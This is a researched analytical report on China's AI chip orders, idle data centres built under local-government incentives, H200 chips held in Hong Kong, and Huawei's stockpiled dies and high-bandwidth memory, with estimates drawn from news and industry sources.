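Tencent was meanwhile spending far more than it had on its 2023 purchases. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, more than six times that of a year earlier. Lau expected equipment to stay expensive through 2027 and then become much cheaper in 2028. A company that wanted chips only as a reserve would have good reason to wait for the lower price, unless it thought it might be unable to buy then. Tencent said that it was mainly building capacity to launch new AI businesses. 韦 (2026) reported in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* that part of the money went on prepayments for computing capacity, which reduced Tencent's free cash flow. A prepayment is better evidence of real demand than an order because the company has already paid, but it doesn't show that the equipment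 has arrived.

This shortage led to the orders for the RTX PRO 5500. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts the price of the 3 million cards the three companies ordered at about $11,400 each. According to Stan, three sources said the companies meant to use the cards mainly for inference. Even if Chinese chips could do the same work, they were also scarce. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company was limiting sales abroad because it was struggling to meet demand in China.

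Three million of the new cards have about the same combined memory speed as the million H20s of 2025, because each card reads its memory only about a third as fast as an H20, which reaches about 4,000 GB/s. A million H20s was roughly a year's supply for these companies in early 2025. The new order has about 2.6 times as much total memory, with 84 GB per card compared with 96 GB for the original H20. After a year and a half of growing demand, the companies could plausibly need an order of this size. They could probably afford it too, since an equal three-way split would come to about $12 billion each, roughly what Tencent spent on capital investment in a single quarter.

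At these prices, a given amount of memory speed costs about 2.7 times as much on an RTX PRO 5500 as it did on a $12,000 H20. A company that bought an extra H20 in early 2025 and now uses it for inference made a good purchase, even if the chip sat idle for a few months.

Resale prices are further evidence that the need is real. Chinese companies avoided Nvidia's RTX 6000D in 2025, but Nvidia has since discontinued it and its price in China has doubled, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026). The RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well as the RTX 6000D. A company has no reason to pay double for a card it does not want, unless it is a reseller that expects the price to rise further.

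The alternatives were also getting worse. Nvidia was cracking down on overseas cloud companies that rented its GPUs to Chinese customers, and its partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million.

But the total for all Chinese customers is much harder to believe. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) reported that orders had passed 10 million cards by early December. At $11,000 each, that is $110 billion, more than six times Nvidia's sales to China in the year to January 2025. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to the company if it could sell competitive products there. Demand has grown since then, but it would have had to more than double for genuine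 orders of a single workstation card to reach $110 billion.

The timing also suggests that buyers inflated their orders. Orders rose from about 6 million to more than 10 million in roughly six weeks, after Nvidia had warned its partners to expect only a small share. But buyers also had real reasons to order more in those weeks. In mid-November BIS made it harder to rent computing power abroad, and ByteDance and others had found in early tests that large numbers of the cards, linked together, could do the initial training of small AI models. Exaggeration therefore cannot explain the whole rise.

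The three largest buyers do not seem to expect to receive all the cards they ordered. 정 reports that they have decided to spend part of next year's budget for Nvidia chips and computing services on Chinese chips instead. They would have less reason to move that money if they were counting on more than $35 billion worth of cards from Nvidia. The orders most likely combine a large real need with an exaggeration of unknown size. Stockpiling probably accounts for little of the total so far, because the companies want to use the cards soon and are unlikely to receive enough to build a reserve.

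That could change, depending on how many cards Nvidia makes and where it sends them. In early November, Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg's sources expected only tens of thousands to arrive over the next few months, or about 1% of the orders. The earlier estimate of 5% to 10% is consistent with this if it covered a longer period. By December, Nvidia reportedly planned to make 6 million cards over one to two years. If most of those went to China, customers there could eventually receive more than half of the 10 million they had ordered. Companies that had inflated their orders could then end up with a stockpile they hadn't intended to build.

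Tansun Technology, a smaller buyer listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards, worth about $230 million at the reported price. It warned shareholders that supply shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

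## How local governments and speculators built data centres ahead of demand

ByteDance, Tencent and the other large buyers expected to use their chips themselves, but many local governments and the investors they attracted built data centres before finding customers. Some of the chips in these centres also ended up idle, which had more to do with land, loans and officials' targets than with fear of the next US rule.

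### The plan to move computing west

Most demand for computing in China comes from the east, while the cheapest land and much of the wind and solar power are inland. TechCentral reported that data centres in the east had struggled to expand because local governments limited their electricity. In response, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme in 2021 and launched it in February 2022. Western centres would take work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while the east would keep services that need an instant answer, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. The plan called for ten clusters in eight regions. The NDRC estimated the cost at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused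 Data Centers Get a Second Life?*

Data centres in western China had the weakness of being far from coastal customers. TechCentral noted that they had already struggled to give these customers near-instant access to their data, and officials aimed to limit the delay to 20 milliseconds by 2025. Remote sites suit training AI models better than inference, because no user is waiting for each step of training and delay therefore matters less.

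Some provinces had been building data centres for years. Guizhou, in the south-west, became a pilot zone for them in 2014 and by 2022 had 23 major ones running or under construction, according to Fortune (2024). In 2021 the NDRC and other agencies told local governments to stop the disorderly construction of data centres and 5G base stations, World Construction Network reported. The South China Morning Post's *China’s NDRC outlines peak-emissions strategy for data centres, 5G networks* reports that the NDRC also restricted the land, finance and tax incentives local governments could offer. The agencies were mainly worried about carbon emissions.

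After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the central government encouraged local officials to build data centres equipped with AI chips, known in China as "intelligent computing centres". By 2024 local governments and companies had announced over 500 of them and completed at least 150, according to an investigation by Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review, summarised in AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025).

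### How a centre went ahead without a customer

Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) traces the problem to how officials report their work. Local governments count the money invested, the racks installed and the nominal computing capacity, while operators care how many hours customers rent the chips for and how much they cost to run. Officials can therefore report a finished centre as a success even if nobody uses it.

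Local governments offered developers land, cheap electricity and subsidies. According to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), construction grants and computing vouchers drew in investors who knew little about the business. Many of the firms in Chen's investigation wanted the subsidies, cheap electricity or access to state loans.

A made-up example shows how such terms can make a bad project attractive to a developer. Suppose a centre with 1,000 chips costs 280 million yuan. The local government pays 56 million, a state bank lends 168 million, and the developer puts in the other 56 million. The centre will be worth 400 million yuan if customers come, and 100 million if they don't. Ignoring interest, if customers come, the developer repays the bank and makes a profit of 176 million. If they don't, the developer loses its 56 million, and the bank and the local government together lose another 124 million.

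On these terms, the developer gains on average if the chance of finding customers is above about 24%, but the project as a whole is worth building only if that chance is above 60%. At 40%, the developer can expect to make about 37 million yuan, while the country can expect to lose 60 million.

Such terms appealed to companies whose old business was shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* connects the boom to the slump in Chinese property, which left people looking for something else to build. MIT Technology Review (2025) describes Xiao Li, a property contractor who became a data-centre project manager in 2023. A contractor knows how to put up a building and connect the power, but keeping thousands of chips working together on one model takes a different skill.

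The chips came through several channels. Traders in Li's circle advertised Nvidia processors on WeChat and boasted of shipments that US rules prohibited, many of them smuggled to Shenzhen. Sometimes the chips arrived before the data centre was built. Sixth Tone dates the start of the boom to the spring of 2023, when companies raced to stockpile AI chips and build data centres to house them.

Investors and local governments built data centres before finding customers. They expected state bodies and state-owned companies to buy the computing power, a project manager at a server company told Reuters. In 郭 (2026), *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, 郭进, an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, compares the approach to property development, with the owner finishing the hall and then waiting for a company to rent it. That can work for offices, which suit many kinds of tenant, but a cluster of AI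 chips is more specialised, and many owners had planned theirs for companies that wanted to train their own large models.

More than 140 of those companies had registered in 2024 to build large models, but only about 10% were still active by the end of the year, according to AIwire. DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and freely available model that other companies could adapt instead of training their own, may have discouraged those that were left. AIwire and Sixth Tone blame R1 for the decline, but it came out in January 2025, after most of the companies had become inactive.

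### What the procurement records contain

Reuters reviewed government procurement documents for these data centres and reported in Malay Mail that state investment rose about tenfold, from just over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The state had invested another 12.4 billion by late July 2025, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang. At that pace, the 2025 total would have been about 22 billion yuan, so spending was levelling off.

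These sums are small next to what the technology companies spend. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times the state total for all of 2024. If all 24.7 billion yuan had gone on chips and servers, it would have bought about 86,000 chips at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier. Nvidia sold several times as many H20s in one quarter of 2025. However, Reuters probably missed a lot of spending, because private investors and many state-owned companies buy outside government procurement.

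Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* counts 128 projects in the first quarter of 2025, with a combined announced investment of more than 430 billion yuan, about 17 times the procurement Reuters found for 2024. Announced totals can include land, buildings and later phases that never start, so they are about as poor a guide to installed chips as the value of unfilled orders.

Reuters also found 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and over 100 in the following 18 months, and took this as a sign that local governments were increasingly worried about their returns. But monthly spending rose about tenfold while monthly cancellations rose about sixfold, so the share of projects that failed may not have grown. However, many of the 2024 projects had had little time to fail.

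Counts of the centres vary widely because they include different kinds of facilities. Chen Yili, an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, said in June 2025 that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres, a figure that must include many ordinary data centres. Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025) counts over 200 AI centres backed by local governments, most of them small.

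| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 500 | AI data-centre projects announced | AIwire |
| 2024 | At least 150 | AI data centres completed | AIwire |
| April 2025 | Over 200 | Completed AI centres with local-government backing | Trivium China |
| June 2025 | At least 7,000 | Licensed computing centres, apparently of all kinds | Malay Mail |
| June 2026 | Over 500 | AI centres in use | Huxiu |
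| June 2026 | Nearly 400 | AI centres planned or under construction | Huxiu |

Local governments own only part of this capacity. According to 郭, the three state telecoms companies hold 28% of the market, cloud companies such as Alibaba 25%, and specialist computing firms 22%. The only other group 郭 lists is local state platforms, which would hold about 25% if the list is complete. 郭 also says that the telecoms companies make money overall and that most of the idle capacity belongs to the local platforms and the smaller specialist firms.

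### Yiwu and Binhai

The largest known plan was in Yiwu, a county near the Gobi Desert in Xinjiang. In 2025, Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, meant to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. A single government-backed compound in Yiwu was to hold about 70% of the planned capacity, according to The Decoder's *China's AI expansion in Xinjiang relies on Nvidia chips*. The same share of the chips would be about 80,000. Local authorities offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, and the cool climate would keep costs down.

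One of the investors, the energy company Nyocor, planned to start with 250 servers containing about 2,000 H100s and lease them to Infinigence AI, which sells computing power. Nyocor had a customer in mind but no legal way to get the chips.

The documents did not reveal how any of the projects would obtain their chips. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* said the compound could train large language models "if they can pull it off". US officials doubted that China could get that many chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The 115,000 figure therefore counts chips that developers hoped to install, and should not be added to an estimate of China's stockpile.

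In July 2025 a company owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, invited bids for 48 servers with 384 H200s, for delivery by the end of the year, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Nvidia could not legally sell these chips in China, but local officials evidently saw little risk in openly seeking them. The tender does not prove that anyone delivered the servers.

Other projects ran out of money. Work on a computing centre in Guangzhou stopped completely in early 2026 after its developer, Nongshang Environment, originally a landscaping business, ran short of cash and shareholders failed to pay in promised capital, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心*.

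### How Beijing responded

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centres in early 2025. Reuters reported that the agency had tightened its review of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. The agency also intended to require a purchase agreement for the computing power and a minimum rate of use, though Reuters' source did not give the thresholds.

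Requiring a purchase agreement makes developers find a customer before they build. In the example above, this would raise the chance of success before anyone had spent the 280 million yuan. The benefit depends largely on who signs, because a local government could meet the requirement on paper by having one of its own companies promise to buy.

Governments tried to increase demand for existing centres with computing vouchers, which pay all or part of a company's bill for renting computing power. A new data centre in Zhengzhou reportedly gave free vouchers to local technology firms. Vouchers can be sensible even if the centre should never have been built. The owner has already paid for the chips, so letting a start-up use them costs little more than the electricity, and the country gains if the start-up's work is worth more than that. But the next developer may count on vouchers as income,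 which is presumably why Huxiu lists them among the causes of the boom.

Beijing planned to pool the spare capacity and sell it. The industry ministry and the three state telecoms companies were working on a national platform that would connect data centres and send each job to a machine with room for it. Chen Yili's presentation gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide. Customers would state how much computing they needed without having to know which chips supplied it, but combining different makers' chips is technically difficult.

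In November 2025, according to investingLive (2025), officials barred new data centres with any state funding from using foreign AI chips, and ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed. Since most Chinese data centres receive some state money, the rule probably reduced local governments' purchases of Nvidia chips more than the NDRC's review did. Local overbuilding since then has presumably added mostly Chinese chips.

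### What had changed by late 2026

The network was growing quickly. By September 2026 the state had approved 17 regional nodes, and the national marketplace had more than 200 providers and over 10,000 business users, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). 郭 reports that the network of nodes had reached 578 pools of computing resources in 31 provinces, and Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* puts the connected share of China's AI computing at about 70%. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry now monitored computing power nationwide.

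These figures don't measure how much computing anyone had sold. A connected centre can still be idle, and 10,000 users is a modest number in a country with tens of millions of businesses. In the summer of 2026 the industry ministry started a campaign to bring cheap computing to small companies and called for experiments with "computing banks" and "computing supermarkets", according to China News Service's *国家首提“算力超市”和“算力银行”，背后藏着一盘算力“大棋”* (2026). This suggests officials thought the existing channels were not reaching enough customers.

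NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said in June 2026 that network delay between the eight hubs, and from every province to the hubs, had fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025. In mid-2025, the project manager who spoke to Reuters had said that many western centres still missed that target. Both statements could be true, because a fast line between hubs does not guarantee a fast connection from a particular centre to a customer. Li also acknowledged that the technology for monitoring and dispatching computing power still needed a breakthrough, according to *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026).

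Construction continued despite the tighter review. TMTPost's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) counts more than 158 data-centre contracts worth over 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026, with both their number and their value up by more than 18% on a year earlier. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June, according to Xinhua. Estimates of average utilisation were around 30%, much as in 2025. If those estimates are roughly right, used and idle capacity both nearly tripled.

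Local governments were also still competing for projects, and some of the new ones were very large. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island. Jiashan county, near Shanghai, opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre. In Qingyang, one of the western clusters, developers broke ground in July on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre with 8,860 racks in its first phase. The NDRC's ban covered only small projects, so it may have encouraged some local governments to propose bigger ones.

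Large projects like these can succeed in the right location. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and close to Beijing, has attracted large technology companies and become one of the biggest AI computing clusters in Asia. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found high vacancy across the country alongside a shortage of AI capacity. It estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of the space it uses. A developer who builds where ByteDance wants to be therefore has a good chance of finding a tenant.

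The newest projects may also face stricter conditions. Securities Times' *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存 新一轮算网建设建立风控闭环* reported in September 2026 that officials now approved projects that already had orders, with specialist operators. The Bank of China and its partners had just promised the industry at least 300 billion yuan in finance, including for 100 major centres. If officials enforce the conditions, the money should go to centres with real customers. A centre can take two or three years to build, so it was too early to tell whether the money would go to such centres.

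Sixth Tone argues for patience, since unused data centres may find uses later. American companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and by some estimates 85% to 95% of it lay unused after the dot-com crash, but it later carried the traffic of Google and Netflix. British investors similarly overbuilt railways in the 1840s. The comparison fits the buildings, power lines and cables, which can last for decades, better than it fits the chips, which are often the most expensive part of an AI data centre and usually lose their value much sooner.

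### How much of this the export controls caused

Much of this building would probably have happened without the controls. Guizhou started eight years before the first chip rule, and the central government was already complaining about disorderly construction in 2021. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme began eight months before the rule. The later rush followed ChatGPT, which also set off a data centre boom in the United States.

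Chinese cities also crowd into industries other than AI. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* cites a review of Chinese cities' latest five-year plans by the research institute of the business newspaper Yicai. Of the country's 293 prefecture-level cities, 257 mentioned drones and other low-flying aircraft, 212 mentioned new materials and 119 mentioned AI. A mention in a plan does not mean that a city built any factories.

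Solar panels are the closest precedent. From the late 2000s Chinese cities competed for panel factories with cheap land and credit, and by 2012 China could make more panels in a year than the whole world installed. When LDK Solar, a manufacturer in the city of Xinyu, could not pay its debts, the city government agreed to cover about 500 million yuan of them. The main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, one of the world's largest producers, went bankrupt in 2013. No foreign government had cut off the industry's supplies, so local incentives alone can produce a glut on this scale. The surviving companies went on to make most of the world's solar panels, but they could export their surplus, while a half-empty data centre in Xinjiang has fewer possible customers.

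The export controls also contributed to the construction. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* argues that foreign restrictions led Beijing to make self-reliance in computing a national goal, and that local officials needed visible results. Data centres were the easiest projects to measure and photograph. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it would help explain why local governments kept building after reports of empty centres had become common. Fear of new rules may also have hurried these investors in 2023, as it did the large technology companies, but the timing fits the excitement over ChatGPT equally well, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

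The export controls also limited the surplus. Without them, the developers in Yiwu could have openly ordered the 115,000 advanced Nvidia chips they wanted. Those chips would have been easier to rent out than the less familiar Chinese ones that many local centres installed instead. But the same cheap loans and free electricity would still have tempted some developers to buy more chips than they could rent out, and western China might now have more idle Nvidia chips.

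## Chips and chip parts waiting in storage

Many local data centres had chips but no customers. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s are stored in Hong Kong, and plenty of customers want them, but the Chinese government has kept most of these chips out of the mainland. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had a different problem because it had bought the processor dies and memory in its stores separately, and neither is any use without the other.

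### Two governments, two permissions

A Chinese company can buy H200s only if BIS in Washington licenses the sale and the NDRC in Beijing approves each purchase. By May 2026 the US had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy up to 100,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

If ten companies used their US licences in full, they could buy about a million H200s. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Even if all of those came from the Hong Kong stock, more than 400,000 chips would have to stay there.

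Deliveries of H200 chips began slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in mid-July that the quantity shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, and a few other companies were expecting similar shipments (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Kessler was counting shipments under US licences. If he was right, and the 600,000 chips were also licensed, nearly all of them reached Hong Kong between mid-July and early November.

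Companies can use the chips without bringing them to the mainland. Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, and Chinese regulators have told companies that they may run H200s there, which the US licences also allow. A laboratory in Shenzhen could train a model on servers in Hong Kong over a fast network link. But Hong Kong has too few suitable data centres and too little spare power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

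The H200s stored in Hong Kong are equivalent in arithmetic speed to about two thirds of Huawei's estimated AI chip output for 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, with the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has better memory.

### Why Beijing held them back

Chinese officials want to reduce the country's reliance on American technology and protect domestic chipmakers' sales. According to AsiaOne's summary of a report by The Information, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese processors for inference. This split roughly matches what the chips can do. Chinese laboratories increasingly run their models on domestic chips, but most still train them on Nvidia's.

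Keeping the H200s out could also help Huawei in the longer term. Its software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and laboratories that can get all the Nvidia chips they want have little reason to use it. Epoch AI suggests that the software could improve if more laboratories had to use it. They would find faults, Huawei would fix them, and the better software would attract more users.

In the short term, though, the policy probably does little for Huawei's sales. Its Ascend 910C was already sold out by August, and domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Keeping out H200s doesn't increase Ascend sales if Huawei has none left, so for now the mainland has less computing power.

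The import limits came after the 2025 pressure against the H20 and the ban on foreign AI chips in new state-funded data centres. Gao (2026) reports in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* that Beijing has since planned to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. In a survey Gao describes, Chinese executives expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30%, which would still leave more than half for foreign chips. The 60 respondents worked in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, so they may not represent the laboratories that train large models.

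In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues predicted that Beijing would drop its opposition to the H20 once Huawei ran out of memory for its own chips. They also thought the opposition might be a bargaining tactic to get a more powerful chip. A year later, both ideas look partly right. Washington offered a better chip, and Beijing let some in as computing power grew scarce, but Beijing has resisted large imports for longer than the prediction implied.

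### Who is paying for them

None of these reports names the owner of the 600,000 chips. The best clue is an August Financial Times report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s meant mainly for China. That is close enough to the Hong Kong figure to suggest that many of the 600,000 chips are Nvidia's unsold stock, or have passed to partners such as Lenovo, which builds the chips into servers. Lenovo had just told its Chinese customers that they could order H200 servers again.

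Chinese companies probably don't own all of the chips. They would have had to buy more than Nvidia's entire August inventory in under three months, while the NDRC approved purchases one at a time. But some of the chips may well belong to companies that have paid and are waiting for an import permit or for space in a Hong Kong data centre.

At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips are worth $18 billion. At 8% interest, holding them costs whoever owns them about $120 million a month, or about $570 million with the storage costs and fall in value assumed earlier. The owner may still have gained on paper, because H200 servers in mainland China cost about three times as much in October 2026 as a year earlier.

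If Nvidia owns the chips, its shareholders bear these costs, and Chinese companies lose only the work they could have done with the chips. Nvidia could reduce its losses by selling elsewhere, because the H200, unlike the H20, has buyers worldwide. If it still holds the chips, it may expect Beijing to relent, or it may have promised them to particular customers.

### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei's stockpile consisted of parts for two chips, the Ascend 910B and its successor, the 910C. The 910B has one die and 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory, and the 910C has two dies and 128 GB. The stored memory came mostly in 16 GB stacks, so each die needs four stacks in either chip.

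The stored dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020, but TSMC made the dies for intermediaries that passed them to Huawei. The US government later considered fining TSMC $1 billion, according to IFP's *the h20 problem*.

Published counts of the dies differ by almost half. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS, gives the lower count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, using SemiAnalysis's own production data.

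The value of Huawei's wafers provides a rough check on both estimates. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies. At an assumed $10,000 each, that is 50,000 wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of Huawei's, so the total would be about 4 million dies, including faulty ones. The lower estimate then implies that half the dies worked, and the higher one that nearly three quarters did. Both rates are plausible for such a large die, so the check supports the rough size of the stock but doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

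Huawei rushed to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while Chinese buyers could still import it legally, which they could until December 2024. News of the planned restriction had leaked months earlier. Huawei learned of it in August and bought mostly from Samsung until the rule arrived, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company*. BIS announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in that last month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. This pattern largely matches Chaton and colleagues' gas model, which predicts that buying speeds up as the cut-off approaches when traders have plenty of warning.

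TrendForce reports that, according to CSIS's sources, Huawei internally estimated that it had stored enough HBM for a year's production. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship about 650,000 910Cs and 150,000 910Bs in 2025, which would take roughly 6 million stacks, or a little over 7 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. A year's supply would be about half of the 13 million stacks. The two figures may still be compatible, since other Chinese companies bought some of the 13 million and Huawei may have been planning for lower production.

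| Stored part | Estimate | Basis | Enough for how many 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | Over 2 million | Officials who spoke to CSIS | 1 million |
| TSMC dies | Over 2.9 million | Production data from Patel and colleagues | 1.45 million |
| HBM, all Chinese buyers | 13 million stacks | Supplier estimates from Patel and colleagues | 1.6 million |
| HBM, Huawei only | 10.4 million stacks | The same total, with an 80% share assumed by Epoch AI | 1.3 million |
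| HBM, Huawei only | A year's needs | Huawei's assessment, reported by TrendForce | Perhaps 0.7 to 0.9 million |

The last column assumes that every chip works. CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs got through packaging, the step that joins the dies to the memory. At that rate, dies for a million chips would yield about 750,000 working chips.

### Why memory set the limit

Two million dies need 8 million stacks of memory, or four per die. If Huawei had only 4 million stacks, it could build a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs, and the other million dies would stay in storage. Getting more dies would not let Huawei build more chips unless it also got more memory.

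The imported stocks of dies and HBM were fairly well matched. At the higher estimate, the TSMC dies would need about 11.6 million stacks of HBM, a little more than Epoch AI thinks Huawei had. At the lower estimate, they would need only 8 million. But Huawei could also get dies from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which would need another 10 million stacks. No Chinese company could make HBM on nearly that scale. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the rules on HBM but not those on TSMC's services or on the machines that print chips, which fits this account.

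Huawei could thus replace its stored dies far more easily than its stored memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a newer and faster type, cost several hundred dollars in late 2025 and about $4,000 a year later. If the price of the older memory rose only fivefold, $100 worth of it stored for two years would cost about $128 in total, under the storage and interest costs assumed earlier, while buying it at the end would cost $500. Some of the rise came from a worldwide memory shortage that Huawei could not have foreseen. But the ban was certain by December 2024, so the purchase would have made sense even if prices had risen much less.

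### How much was left in 2026

Epoch AI estimated how many memory stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and used some of them to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of all chips failed in packaging and their memory was lost, Huawei used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

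This result depends heavily on the 80% share, which is a guess. At 70%, Huawei would have had memory left for only 150,000 chips, and at 90%, enough for 410,000. Epoch AI also estimates that memory imported illegally in 2025 left more of the old stock unused, which would raise the number of 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026 to 430,000. It calls that part of the calculation highly speculative.

SemiAnalysis had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026. In Epoch AI's model, the memory runs out during 2026. Huawei does not publish its inventory and nobody outside the company has counted it, so both forecasts rely on estimates of how much Huawei has used.

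Several reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that little remains in storage. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, according to Stan. TrendForce reports that the price of the 910C rose from around 90,000 yuan at the beginning of the year to more than 110,000 by September. This increase would be odd if Huawei had a large reserve of parts for the chip, though growing demand could have raised the price even with some parts left.

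Huawei's request that customers find memory for the 960DT is only weak evidence that its stored stacks have run out, because it could have asked while it still had old stacks for 910Cs. The stored stacks are an older type that would be too slow for a new flagship. They don't fit the Ascend 950DT either, which needs faster 24 GB stacks. Because the stacks are old, Huawei also has good reason to use up the rest quickly, while customers still want the 910C.

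Huawei has avoided the collapse in output that SemiAnalysis thought possible. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. Half of these are 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. The 950PR reads its memory at half the speed of the 910C, so Huawei designed it for the part of inference that depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei has kept up its output partly by making a chip suited to a narrower range of tasks.

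Replacing the stockpile depends on China's memory makers. CXMT, the largest, has begun making HBM3E on a small scale and plans to expand considerably in 2027, according to TrendForce. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. That estimate may be optimistic, because no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

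### Blocked deliveries and early purchases

The H200s were idle because they needed an import permit, or space and power in Hong Kong, and Huawei's dies were idle because they needed memory. Both stocks could go into use quickly once those needs were met, because there was demand for them, which many local data centres lacked.

Huawei acquired the memory and the dies for different reasons. The memory is a clear case of buying ahead. Huawei knew a ban was coming and bought far more than it could use at once, most of it in the final months. The dies are a less clear case because the ban on supplying Huawei was already in force. Although it faced no deadline, Huawei had every reason to take as many dies as it could before somebody discovered the arrangement.

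Nvidia made the H200s for customers who wanted to use them immediately, and the Chinese government then held up the deliveries. A few buyers may have rushed to order in case Washington withdrew its permission, but there is no sign that this explains most of the stock. The 600,000 chips could still become a useful reserve for China. If computing power grew scarce enough, Beijing could approve the imports, unless Washington had already revoked the licences.

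## How much installed capacity is idle, and why

Published estimates put the share of China's computing capacity in use at anywhere from below 5% to more than 70%. They differ mainly because they count different things, and some aren't about AI chips at all.

| Share in use | Origin | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | State Information Centre | Ordinary processors in companies' own servers | 2024 |
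| As low as 20% | Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr | Newly built computing resources | By March 2025 |
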